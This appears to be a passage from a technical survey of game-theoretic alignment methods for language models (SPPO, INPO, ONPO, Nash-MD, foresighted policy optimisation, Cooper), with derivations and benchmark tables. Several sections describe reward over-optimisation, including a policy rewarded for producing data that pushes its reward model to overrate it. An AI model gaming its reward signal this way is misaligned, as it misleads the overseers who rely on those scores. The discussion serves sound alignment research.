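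Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned this argument into a training method, SPPO. Its ideal update is Hedge,

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y beats πₜ)),

with η of order 1/√T, and the averaged policy has a duality gap of order 1/√T.

The practical version generates K responses to each prompt, estimates each response's win rate p̂ by comparing it with the others, and fits log(πₜ₊₁/πₜ) to η(p̂ − 1/2). Here η/2 approximates the logarithm of the normalising constant. By Hoeffding's lemma, that logarithm lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so the approximation is accurate only when the step size η is small.

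SPPO fits each response's own change in probability, whereas DPO fits only the difference between the changes for two responses. DPO's loss can therefore decrease even when both responses become less likely, as long as the dispreferred response's probability falls further. SPPO's approach, however, requires about K² queries to the preference model per prompt.

### Iterative Nash policy optimisation

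Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid estimating win rates. Their method, INPO, also charges each player for moving away from the reference policy, so the payoff is

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

This game has a unique equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy π*. The ideal update is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y beats πₜ)).

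It pulls the policy's log-probabilities a fraction ηβ of the way back towards the reference and then favours responses with high win rates.

To carry this out, INPO draws pairs of responses from the current policy and obtains one preference for each pair. Let s(y) be the logarithm of the factor by which a candidate policy π exceeds the pulled-back policy:

s(y) = log π(y) − (1 − ηβ) log πₜ(y) − ηβ log π_ref(y).

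The next policy is the one that minimises the average of

(s(winner) − s(loser) − η/2)².

The target gap between winner and loser is η/2 for every pair, but a response's s depends on how often it wins. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons has a target gap of +η/2 in 70% of them and −η/2 in the rest, so its s settles 0.2η above the average. A response that wins 40% settles 0.1η below. The difference, 0.3η, is η times the difference in their win rates, as the ideal update requires. This works only if both responses in each pair come from πₜ.

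With a step size of √(D/T)/G, the averaged policy has a duality gap of order G√(D/T). Here D is the largest divergence of any allowed policy from the starting policy, and G is either 1 or β times the largest log-ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference's, whichever is larger. The paper uses η for the inverse of the step size, so its η grows as √T.

Developers would rather deploy the last policy, and the KL penalty makes a guarantee for it possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that

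KL(π* ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π* ‖ πₜ) + 8G²η².

Each round removes a fraction ηβ of the remaining divergence, and the last term accounts for overshooting. With a fixed step size, the bound converges to about 8G²η/β. If the step size shrinks as 2/(β(t + 2)), the divergence after T rounds is at most 32G²/(β²(T + 1)). The 1/T rate for the last policy therefore requires a different step-size schedule from the one that gives the 1/√T rate for the averaged policy.

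In the three-response cycle, a small penalty can make the policy converge to equilibrium instead of moving away from it. Suppose the three groups of annotators are equal in size, so that each response beats the next 67% of the time, and the reference policy is the even mixture, which is also the equilibrium. With η = 1 and no penalty, a policy close to the even mixture spirals outwards, and its distance from equilibrium grows by 0.46% per round. With a penalty of only β = 0.01, the distance shrinks by 0.53% per round.

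*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* had already proved a 1/T rate for the last policy with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference. The blend's probabilities are proportional to πₜ^(1−ηβ) · π_ref^(ηβ). This removes G from the bound, which becomes 8/(β²(T + 1)). Removing G can matter a lot for text. If a policy doubles the probability of every token in a 500-token response, the log-ratio is 347, so G is about 35 at β = 0.1. But normalising the blend requires a sum over all possible responses, so the practical version of Nash-MD only approximates the blend. INPO instead samples from the current policy, which is easy.

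In both algorithms, the equilibrium gives a strong guarantee only if β is small. The equilibrium policy's win rate against a rival can be below 50% by up to β times the rival's divergence from the reference. For a rival that returns the best of 100 reference responses, this divergence is at most log 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6 (a tighter limit than the 4.6 used earlier), so at β = 0.1 the equilibrium only rules out the rival winning more than 86% of the time. INPO's experiments used β = 1/600, which reduces the possible shortfall to less than one percentage point. But at that value, the bound on the last policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at least 11.5 million divided by T + 1, so guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 would take about 115 million rounds.

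### Optimistic Nash policy optimisation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, obtain a faster rate for the averaged policy by predicting the next win rates. Their algorithm, ONPO, keeps an auxiliary policy π′ₜ, which takes ordinary Hedge steps on the win rates observed so far. The policy that generates responses takes one further step from it, using the latest win rates as a forecast:

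πₜ(y) ∝ π′ₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y beats πₜ₋₁)).

This is Optimistic Hedge in self-play. No response's win rate can change by more than the total change in the policy's probabilities. The forecast errors therefore cancel in the regret bound when η is at most 1/2, and the duality gap is of order 1/T.

The cancellation fails if the game includes a KL penalty, because the payoff then contains log-ratios that can change much more than the probabilities do. ONPO therefore leaves the penalty out, but INPO's last-policy guarantee depends on that penalty and so does not carry over. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that the last iterate of Optimistic Hedge can converge arbitrarily slowly in zero-sum games, even though its average converges at a rate of 1/T.

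### From the averaged policy to the last one

Cai and colleagues' main result is a general way to turn a guarantee for the average policy into one for the last iterate. The learner uses its usual algorithm to produce policies π₁, π₂ and so on, but in round t it plays their running average, π̄ₜ. The last policy played is therefore the average, which already has the guarantee.

The difficulty is that the background algorithm needs win rates against πₜ, while the opponent is now playing π̄ₜ. Linearity solves this:

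P(y beats πₜ) = t · P(y beats π̄ₜ) − (t − 1) · P(y beats π̄ₜ₋₁).

The reduction gives a last-iterate gap of order (log d)/T when applied to Optimistic Hedge with d choices. This guarantee holds in every round. If it only had to hold in a final round chosen in advance, a learner could run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and play the average in the last one.

The reduction is less useful for language models than its rate suggests. It covers the games of SPPO and ONPO, but a KL penalty breaks the linearity it requires. The last policy is also a mixture of T networks, so the developer must store them all or train one network to imitate the mixture, which adds error. A developer who wants to deploy a single model could train one this way after any self-play method.

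Errors in the win rates are another obstacle. In round 100, the formula multiplies the two measured win rates by 100 and 99, so an error of 0.01 in each can produce an error of almost 2 in a quantity between 0 and 1. When players see only the payoff of their own choice, Cai and colleagues' convergence rate slows to about (d/T)^(1/5), so the method needs more rounds than there are possible responses.

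### Benchmark results

INPO's main experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran for three rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight responses to every prompt, and another model supplied the preferences. The table gives percentage win rates on two benchmarks, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts for response length, and Arena-Hard contains 500 difficult technical questions.

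| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

INPO beats iterative DPO by a wide margin whether its preferences come from a preference model or from a Bradley-Terry reward model, whose preferences cannot contain cycles. On AlpacaEval, INPO with the preference model scores 14.3 points higher than iterative DPO with a reward model, and INPO with the reward model scores 9.3 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the update rather than from dropping transitivity. Some of the rest may come from the preference model being more accurate in general. Removing the KL penalty, which the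 last-policy theorem depends on, lowered INPO's score by about one point on each benchmark.

The ONPO experiments used the preference model throughout and two starting models.

| Method | Mistral 7B: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 | 31.9 |
| SPPO | 33.1 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
| INPO | 35.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | 37.0 |
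| ONPO | 42.8 | 29.7 | 48.6 | 36.4 |

Zhang and colleagues say that these results agree with ONPO's better bound, but the link is weak. ONPO ran for only three rounds on Mistral and five on Llama, and its step size, η = 100, was 200 times the largest its theorem allows. It also returned the last policy, which the theorem does not cover. ONPO fits two policies in every round, so extra training may explain part of its lead.

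INPO used a step of 200, but its averaged-policy theorem gives about 1.2 for three rounds with D = 4.6 and G = 1. Steps that small would barely change the model in three rounds. Each round, a response with a 70% win rate would gain only about 43% in probability relative to one with a 40% win rate. A step of 200 sets a target so far from the current policy that the network probably never gets close to it, and the optimiser's learning rate then limits how far the policy actually moves.

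Both methods also trained on the best and worst of eight responses. INPO used a knockout tournament with 11 comparisons to find them. Both methods' losses are derived for two random responses, so the averaging argument above no longer applies exactly.

The benchmarks compare each policy with one fixed set of answers, while the equilibrium concerns the strongest possible opponent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* comes closer to testing against such an opponent by comparing 14 summarisation policies with one another, using a large language model as the judge. The best policy was a version of Nash-MD trained against a mixture of the current policy and the reference, weighted mostly towards the current policy. It beat all 13 others. Its closest rival won 47% of their comparisons, and standard RLHF won 40%. A policy trained only to beat the starting model lost to RLHF 85% of the time.

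This is not clear evidence that Nash learning is better than RLHF. The researchers did not tune the methods heavily, and they note that the comparison also depends on the quality of the learned reward and preference models. The policy trained against the starting model beat that model less often than any other trained policy did, so its result may reflect poor optimisation as well as the choice of opponent.

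### Letting the second policy see the first response

Pásztor and colleagues make the players move in sequence. A Leader policy writes a response, and a Follower policy reads it and tries to write one that annotators prefer. Each pays a KL penalty relative to its own reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique. (In another kind of leader-follower game, the follower is a reward model trained on the policy's responses.)

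Without penalties, the Follower in the opening example answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The Leader therefore wins 40% of the time with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, so it always chooses A. Randomising would not help, because the Follower sees the chosen response before it moves. The Leader's answer is consistent, but its guarantee is weaker, 40% instead of the 50% that the Nash mixture secures against an opponent who cannot see its choice. Each response again has a single score, its win rate against the best reply, but this score does not depend on which pairs are in the data.

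The Follower can also be useful after training. If it receives its previous answer as input each time, it goes from A to C to B, so a user sees all three candidates in three responses. Three independent draws from the Nash mixture would include all three 18% of the time. This helps when a model has learned from people with differing preferences but has to satisfy one user.

Pásztor and colleagues train both players with gradient steps at different speeds. In their experiments, on models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower consistently outperformed RLHF and Nash baselines, while the Leader performed about as well as the approximate Nash policy. The Follower could also improve responses from other models without further training. The Follower needs at least two responses to be generated per prompt to have its advantage.

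### Choosing between the two games

The table compares self-play with the pessimistic game on a fixed set of comparisons.

| | Policy and reward model | Two policies |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A policy that seeks high scores and a reward model that lowers them while fitting the comparisons | A policy and a copy of itself |
| Preference signal | Scores fitted to human comparisons | Direct comparisons by people or by a preference model |
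| Equilibrium | The policy with the best worst-case value over plausible reward models | A policy that no other beats more than half the time, apart from the KL penalty |
| What small regret certifies | The averaged policy's worst-case value is close to the best possible | No policy beats the averaged policy by much |
| Rate in T | 1/√T for SPAC, plus an error from limited data | 1/√T for SPPO and INPO, 1/T for ONPO; 1/T for INPO's last policy, measured in KL |
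| Output policy | Averaged in the proofs, last in most experiments | Averaged in the proofs, last in the experiments; only INPO and Nash-MD have a theorem for the last policy |

The rates for two policies assume exact win rates, so they leave out the error from having a limited number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues leave the analysis of this error for INPO to future work. The earlier results on greedy sampling and generalised bilinear preferences cover learning from limited comparisons, but under stronger assumptions. Self-play also never tests responses that the policy does not produce.

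A reward model is the better choice when preferences are close to transitive. In principle, it needs far less data, because 100 responses have 99 independent reward differences but 4,950 pairwise probabilities. It also needs less computation, since ranking 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 499,500. The developer can store and reuse each score, but a win rate against the current policy goes out of date whenever the policy changes. The score gap between two responses also stays informative when both would beat a weak opponent almost every time.

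The preference game has the stronger case when annotators' disagreements produce cycles, or when the data come from many policies. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the estimated probability that one response beats another does not depend on which policy generated the pair. A developer can therefore keep the same preference model between rounds and add new comparisons to it, while a reward model may need refitting. Preference models also seem to predict human choices better. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models at about 70% and cite evidence that preference models clearly exceed it. Their ONPO paper also cites a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model that performed about as well as reward models based on a 13-billion-parameter model.

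Developers can also combine the two. In the INPO experiment with a reward model, eight scores per prompt replaced the tournament's 11 comparisons. The policy still gained 21.6 points on AlpacaEval over the starting model, compared with 26.6 points with the preference model.

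## What happens when the policy shapes the data its reward model is trained on?

External regret scores alternative policies using only the reward models that arose during training. But when developers refit the reward model each round on the current policy's responses, a different policy would have led to different reward models and therefore different scores.

### Policy regret

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A with true reward 1 and B with true reward 3. The first reward model scores A correctly but scores B at 0. After each round, annotators compare the policy's response with a reference response whose true reward is 0. They make enough comparisons that the refitted reward model scores the policy's response correctly.

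A policy that picks A in two rounds collects a total score of 2, and the reward model never changes. B would have scored 0 under that reward model in both rounds, so the policy's external regret is zero. But if the policy had picked B in both rounds, annotators would have corrected B's score after the first, and B would have earned 3 in the second, for a total of 3.

Policy regret counts this difference. (The "policy" in the name can be any rule for making choices, not only a language model.) Let V(π, r) be the policy's payoff, and let rₜ(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁) be the reward model that training produces in round t after those policies. Then

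policy regret = max_π Σₜ V(π, rₜ(π, …, π)) − Σₜ V(πₜ, rₜ(π₁, …, πₜ₋₁)).

In the example it is 1 after two rounds and 1,997 after 1,000 rounds, while external regret stays at zero.

No learner can keep policy regret low in every environment. Suppose one of two opening moves makes every later payoff 1, the other makes every later payoff 0, and a coin flip decides which is which. Any learner chooses the bad opening half the time, so its expected policy regret is about T/2. Its external regret is zero, because both choices give the same payoff in each later round. Early mistakes are usually easier to correct in preference training, since annotators can still judge a neglected response later.

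PbPO bounds cumulative suboptimality, which avoids the problem because the true reward does not depend on the policy's data. But its proof assumes that at least one candidate reward model matches the true reward. SPAC and APPO avoid the problem by using a fixed set of judgements that the policy cannot influence. The difficult case is when new data keep arriving and no candidate reward model is right everywhere.

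### The policy as leader

This case can be written as a leader-follower game. The policy leads by committing to a way of responding, and developers then fit the reward model to the data that result. (In the earlier Stackelberg game, both players were policies.) Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, express the leader's problem as a bilevel objective, meaning one optimisation inside another:

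maximise F(θ) = J(θ, w*(θ)), where w*(θ) minimises L(θ, w).

The policy has weights θ, and the reward model has weights w. J is the KL-regularised objective under the reward model's scores, and L is the reward model's loss on responses from the policy.

Suppose the reward depends only on a response's length. Let y be the length in hundreds of words and y(4 − y) the true reward, which peaks at 4 for 200 words and falls to zero at 400. The reward model can only award a fixed number of points, w, per hundred words, so its score is wy. If all its data come from responses of length y, the best fit is w = 4 − y. The policy maximises wy − 0.1y², where 0.1y² stands in for the KL penalty.

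With small alternating updates, the players settle at 333 words and w = 0.67. The true reward and the reward model's score are both 2.22 there, so the reward model has no error on its data, and no other length would do better under that reward model. Neither player has any external regret once settled. But a policy that always wrote 182 words would have led to w = 2.18 and a true reward of 3.97. After subtracting the penalty, its payoff is 3.64, compared with 1.11 at 333 words, so policy regret grows by about 2.5 per round.

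### The missing gradient term

Ordinary alternation treats the reward model as fixed during each policy update. The full gradient of F has a second term:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂w) · (dw*/dθ), with dw*/dθ = −[∂²L/∂w²]⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂w∂θ.

Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the parameter-steering gradient. In the length example, the ordinary gradient at 333 words is w − 0.2y = 0, so training stops. Increasing y lowers the next fitted w by the same amount, so the steering term is −y = −3.33, which pushes the policy towards shorter responses.

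The two terms combine into an "effective reward" for each response, equal to its score plus g · I(x, y). The vector g is the gradient of the score with respect to w, averaged over the policy's responses. I(x, y) is the influence function, which measures how the fitted weights would change if the training data contained slightly more of that response.

This correction is simple when annotators give numerical ratings and the reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, including a constant, fitted exactly by least squares. The steering term for each response then equals its true reward minus its score, so the effective reward is the true reward. Even when the reward model gives every response the same score, and its ordinary gradient therefore provides no guidance, the full gradient points towards better responses.

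This explains why the missing term helps and why it is hard to compute. Computing it exactly requires the true reward of responses that nobody has rated. The equality also depends on the constant feature, which cancels when two responses are compared, so the equality may not hold for Bradley-Terry data.

Optimising F also raises a safety concern, because F is the score after refitting. If refitting leaves that score too high, optimising F rewards the policy for producing data that inflate it. Gauthier and colleagues note that the extra term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them. The correction therefore depends on annotators who are hard to mislead.

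### How alignment collapse develops

Gauthier and colleagues use "alignment collapse" to mean the failure of ordinary alternation to reach the leader's solution. In their account, it begins like ordinary over-optimisation, with policy updates favouring responses that the reward model overrates. Refitting the reward model to the new responses may correct its errors on them, but by then the policy has already moved towards other overrated responses.

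They also prove that a linear reward model can settle into a stable but poor equilibrium, much as in the length example. If the policy best-responds in every round, it moves only along the initial reward model's direction and ends up past the best point on that line.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the steering term to the policy's objective. The exact version needs the inverse of a matrix with one row for every reward-model weight, which is impractical for large models. For numerical ratings, the "relaxed" version instead uses

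−(score − true reward) · ‖gradient of the score with respect to w‖².

It lowers the payoff of overrated responses but still needs the true reward. The "lookahead" version instead uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. If the latest update lowered the score, the response was probably overrated. For comparisons, both versions use the error in the predicted win probability.

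### The collapse experiments

The first simulation used a linear reward model and a policy that chose 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true reward. Under ordinary alternation, the policy increasingly exploited the other 47, and the true reward fell. Relaxed FPO came close to the optimum.

The second simulation used ten numbers and a neural reward model with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the ordinary policy approached the optimum and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO converged to it. These results held over five random seeds. Either of two simpler changes also made ordinary alternation do much better. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past data let the policy approach the optimum. Increasing the number of stored examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

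The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and trained only the last layer of a small reward model. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight responses to one prompt, and the algorithm trained it on the highest-scoring response, with or without the FPO correction. Another model then compared answers from the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

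| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary alternation | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary alternation | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version had the advantage of more information. In each iteration, it used the simulated annotator's preferences for all eight candidates, while ordinary alternation used only the preference for the selected one. Over the whole run, the relaxed version used 4,000 judgements and ordinary alternation used 500.

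Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, and its lead is small. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, which corresponds to 0.057 for a two-sided test, and all training runs used the same seed. But Lookahead FPO's estimates had the same sign as the simulated annotator's measure of overrating about 93% of the time, so the approximation seems reasonable in this run.

The "true reward" is also a poor stand-in for human judgement, because it came from a frozen copy of the starting model and was higher for text that was more predictable to that model. The comparisons on TruthfulQA did not include the starting model, so they do not show whether ordinary training made the policy worse. The simulations are good evidence that collapse can happen, but the evidence that it happens in language models is therefore weak.

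### Stackelberg self-annotation

The policy has even more influence when it also labels the data. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 2,000 human comparisons and has the policy rank its own responses to new prompts. It trains the policy as the leader in a game where the follower is a worst-case distribution of preferences, which is intended to protect the policy from errors in its own labels.

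For each comparison, the policy implies a gap between the winner's reward and the loser's, as in DPO. The follower may shift these gaps by at most ε on average, and chooses the shift that makes the comparisons least likely. The leader then takes a proximal step, maximising its worst-case objective minus the penalty (λ/2)‖π − πₜ‖², which keeps the new policy close to the last one.

Their convergence theorem assumes that the leader's objective is strongly concave near the equilibrium for every distribution the follower may choose, and that a small change in the policy causes at most a proportionally small change in the distribution of gaps. Under these assumptions, players that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it linearly, meaning that their distance from it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

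As printed, however, the update would leave the policy unchanged. The follower's choices lie around the old policy's gaps, so the worst-case value does not depend on the new policy and only the penalty affects the update. The step makes sense only if the follower's choices change with the new policy.

A proximal step can still determine whether the updates converge. In the length example, if developers refit w completely in each round and the policy then fully optimises against it, any deviation from 333 words grows fivefold per round. With a proximal penalty of λ = 2, the deviation instead shrinks by 55% per round. With λ = 0.1, it triples each round, even though the policy's objective is strongly concave and w changes smoothly with the length. The updates in this example converge only if λ is above 0.4.

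The robustness claim is less convincing. Chu and colleagues derive in closed form that, if the gaps can take any value, the follower lowers the average log-likelihood by exactly ε, whatever the policy. The robust objective is then DPO's objective minus a constant, so both have the same solution. Their regret bound of 2ε adds little because its performance measure, as printed, depends only on the distribution of gaps, not on the policy. Any practical benefit would have to come from other parts of the method, such as its limits on the gaps or the self-annotation.

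### Joint training in practice

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), an early example of joint training, borrowed its design from generative adversarial networks, where one model generates samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. Its reward model learns to score reference answers, which GPT-4 wrote for 20,000 prompts, above the policy's responses. A second loss term keeps the reward model's scores consistent with human comparisons. The policy then trains against the updated reward model.

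The baselines used a fixed reward model trained on human comparisons for the same prompts. The table shows results after one round, starting from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model already trained to follow instructions. A separate reward model, trained on more human data, supplied the scores. Wins are against the starting model, with ties counted separately. RRHF trains the policy to rank responses in the same order as the reward model.

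| Policy update | Score, fixed | Score, adversarial | Wins, fixed | Wins, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.582 | 1.623 | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| RRHF | 2.201 | 2.302 | 62.8% | 69.6% |
| DPO | 2.445 | 2.633 | 68.9% | 74.2% |

The adversarial reward model also predicted human choices better, with 67.1% accuracy against 63.0%. GPT-4's answers gave it extra information, but they do not explain the whole gain, since fine-tuning the starting model directly on them gave a score of only 2.310. Without the second loss term, accuracy fell to 56.6%.

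Only rejection sampling ran for three rounds, so the RRHF and DPO results test only one reward-model update. Over those rounds, the gap between adversarial training and training with a fixed reward model widened. Retraining the reward model from its original weights each round worked throughout. Continuing from the previous round's weights gave the best policy in the second round but failed in the third, and the reward model's predicted probabilities became much less accurate.

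*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both the policy and the reward model at every training step, using mathematics problems with known answers. The reward model takes the correct answer as input when it scores the policy's response. To update the reward model, the algorithm selects a response that a rule-based checker accepts, and an assistant model rewrites the reasoning so that it reaches a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered version. The checker works for choosing positive examples because 96% of the responses it accepts are correct, though it accepts only 63% of correct responses.

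Hong and colleagues trained two small models on 10,000 problems. The baselines used either the checker alone or the same reward model without further updates. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. These averages were recomputed from the individual results because two printed averages for Qwen do not match them.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
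|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 54.6 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Cooper | 58.0 | 42.7 |

With a fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's training reward rose to nearly 1, while its accuracy on test problems began to collapse at around step 120. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed near 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on a separate test remained close to 89.7%.

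Joint updates therefore prevented a severe failure, but they beat the checker alone by only about half a point. Cooper avoided collapse without a steering term, so ordinary alternation does not always lead to collapse, probably because the checker gave the reward model reliable labels throughout. Such labels would be harder to get for open-ended writing, where no rule can determine whether a response is correct.

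Neither *Adversarial Preference Optimization* nor *Cooper* reports regret. Gauthier and colleagues could have calculated cumulative suboptimality in their simulations, where the true reward is known, but they plot the true reward over time instead. These experiments therefore show whether particular training loops work, but do not test the rates the theory predicts.

### Does the theory still guide training?

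Neural training breaks the main assumptions behind these guarantees. Gauthier and colleagues checked convexity at 81 points during their neural simulation, and the reward model's loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all of them. The reward model is also fitted only approximately. Cooper updates it once per training step, and the Llama experiment updated it only 125 times in total. All these methods also evaluate individual trained policies instead of the averaged policy.

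One reply is that the theory can still guide step sizes and update frequency, and the evidence broadly supports this. In the earlier two-response game, the loop was steadier when the reward player responded to all past policies instead of only the latest. Keeping the full history also helped in the neural simulation, and Wolf and colleagues' results with pooled comparisons fit the same pattern.

The theory is much less useful for choosing training settings. Its step size controls changes in response probabilities, while a developer sets a learning rate for network weights. The relation between the two depends on the network and changes during training. ONPO, for example, did well with a step size far above its theorem's limit. The regret bounds also do not predict the advantage that *Adversarial Preference Optimization* found experimentally in retraining from the original weights. Developers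 would do better to measure how much the scores of a fixed set of responses change after each refit, and to slow the policy's updates if the changes keep growing.

A well-chosen step size cannot correct a bad equilibrium. With λ = 2, the policy in the length example converges smoothly, but still to 333 words. For ordinary alternation to reach a better length, the reward model must be able to represent the declining value of extra words, and it must be fitted to data from several lengths.
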